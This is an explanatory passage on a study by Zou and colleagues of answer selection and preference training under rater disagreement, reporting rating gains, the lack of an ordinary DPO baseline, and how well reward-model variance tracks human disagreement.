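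Zou and colleagues used one set of raters to choose answers and another to evaluate them. Picking the answer with the highest mean gave an average rating of 7.56, and the KL rule raised it to 7.84. A version that also prefers the least disputed of the near-best answers reached 8.08. Its gain over the highest-mean rule was 0.13 on the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed least, and 1.04 on the fifth where they disagreed most. On that last fifth, it won on 51 of 100 prompts, tied on 45 and lost on 4. Because the gain grows with disagreement, it is much better evidence of robustness than an equal gain on all prompts would be.

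The result does not validate the training methods. Zou and colleagues also had people rate answers from policies trained with rDPO and with conservative DPO, whose loss is nearly the same as that of TPO's label ball. These policies scored 8.17 and 7.80, both higher than the original model. But without ratings for a policy trained with ordinary DPO, the improvement can't be attributed to the robust loss.

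In the same work, Zou and colleagues measured how well a reward model can stand in for the raters. They rewrote each answer in several ways and recorded how much its reward score varied. The rank correlation between this variation and human disagreement was 0.65, which fell to 0.41 after they controlled for average reward and length. The reward model identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement. It doesn't show who disagrees, so a developer would still need ratings from German cooks to know whether a robust policy serves them.
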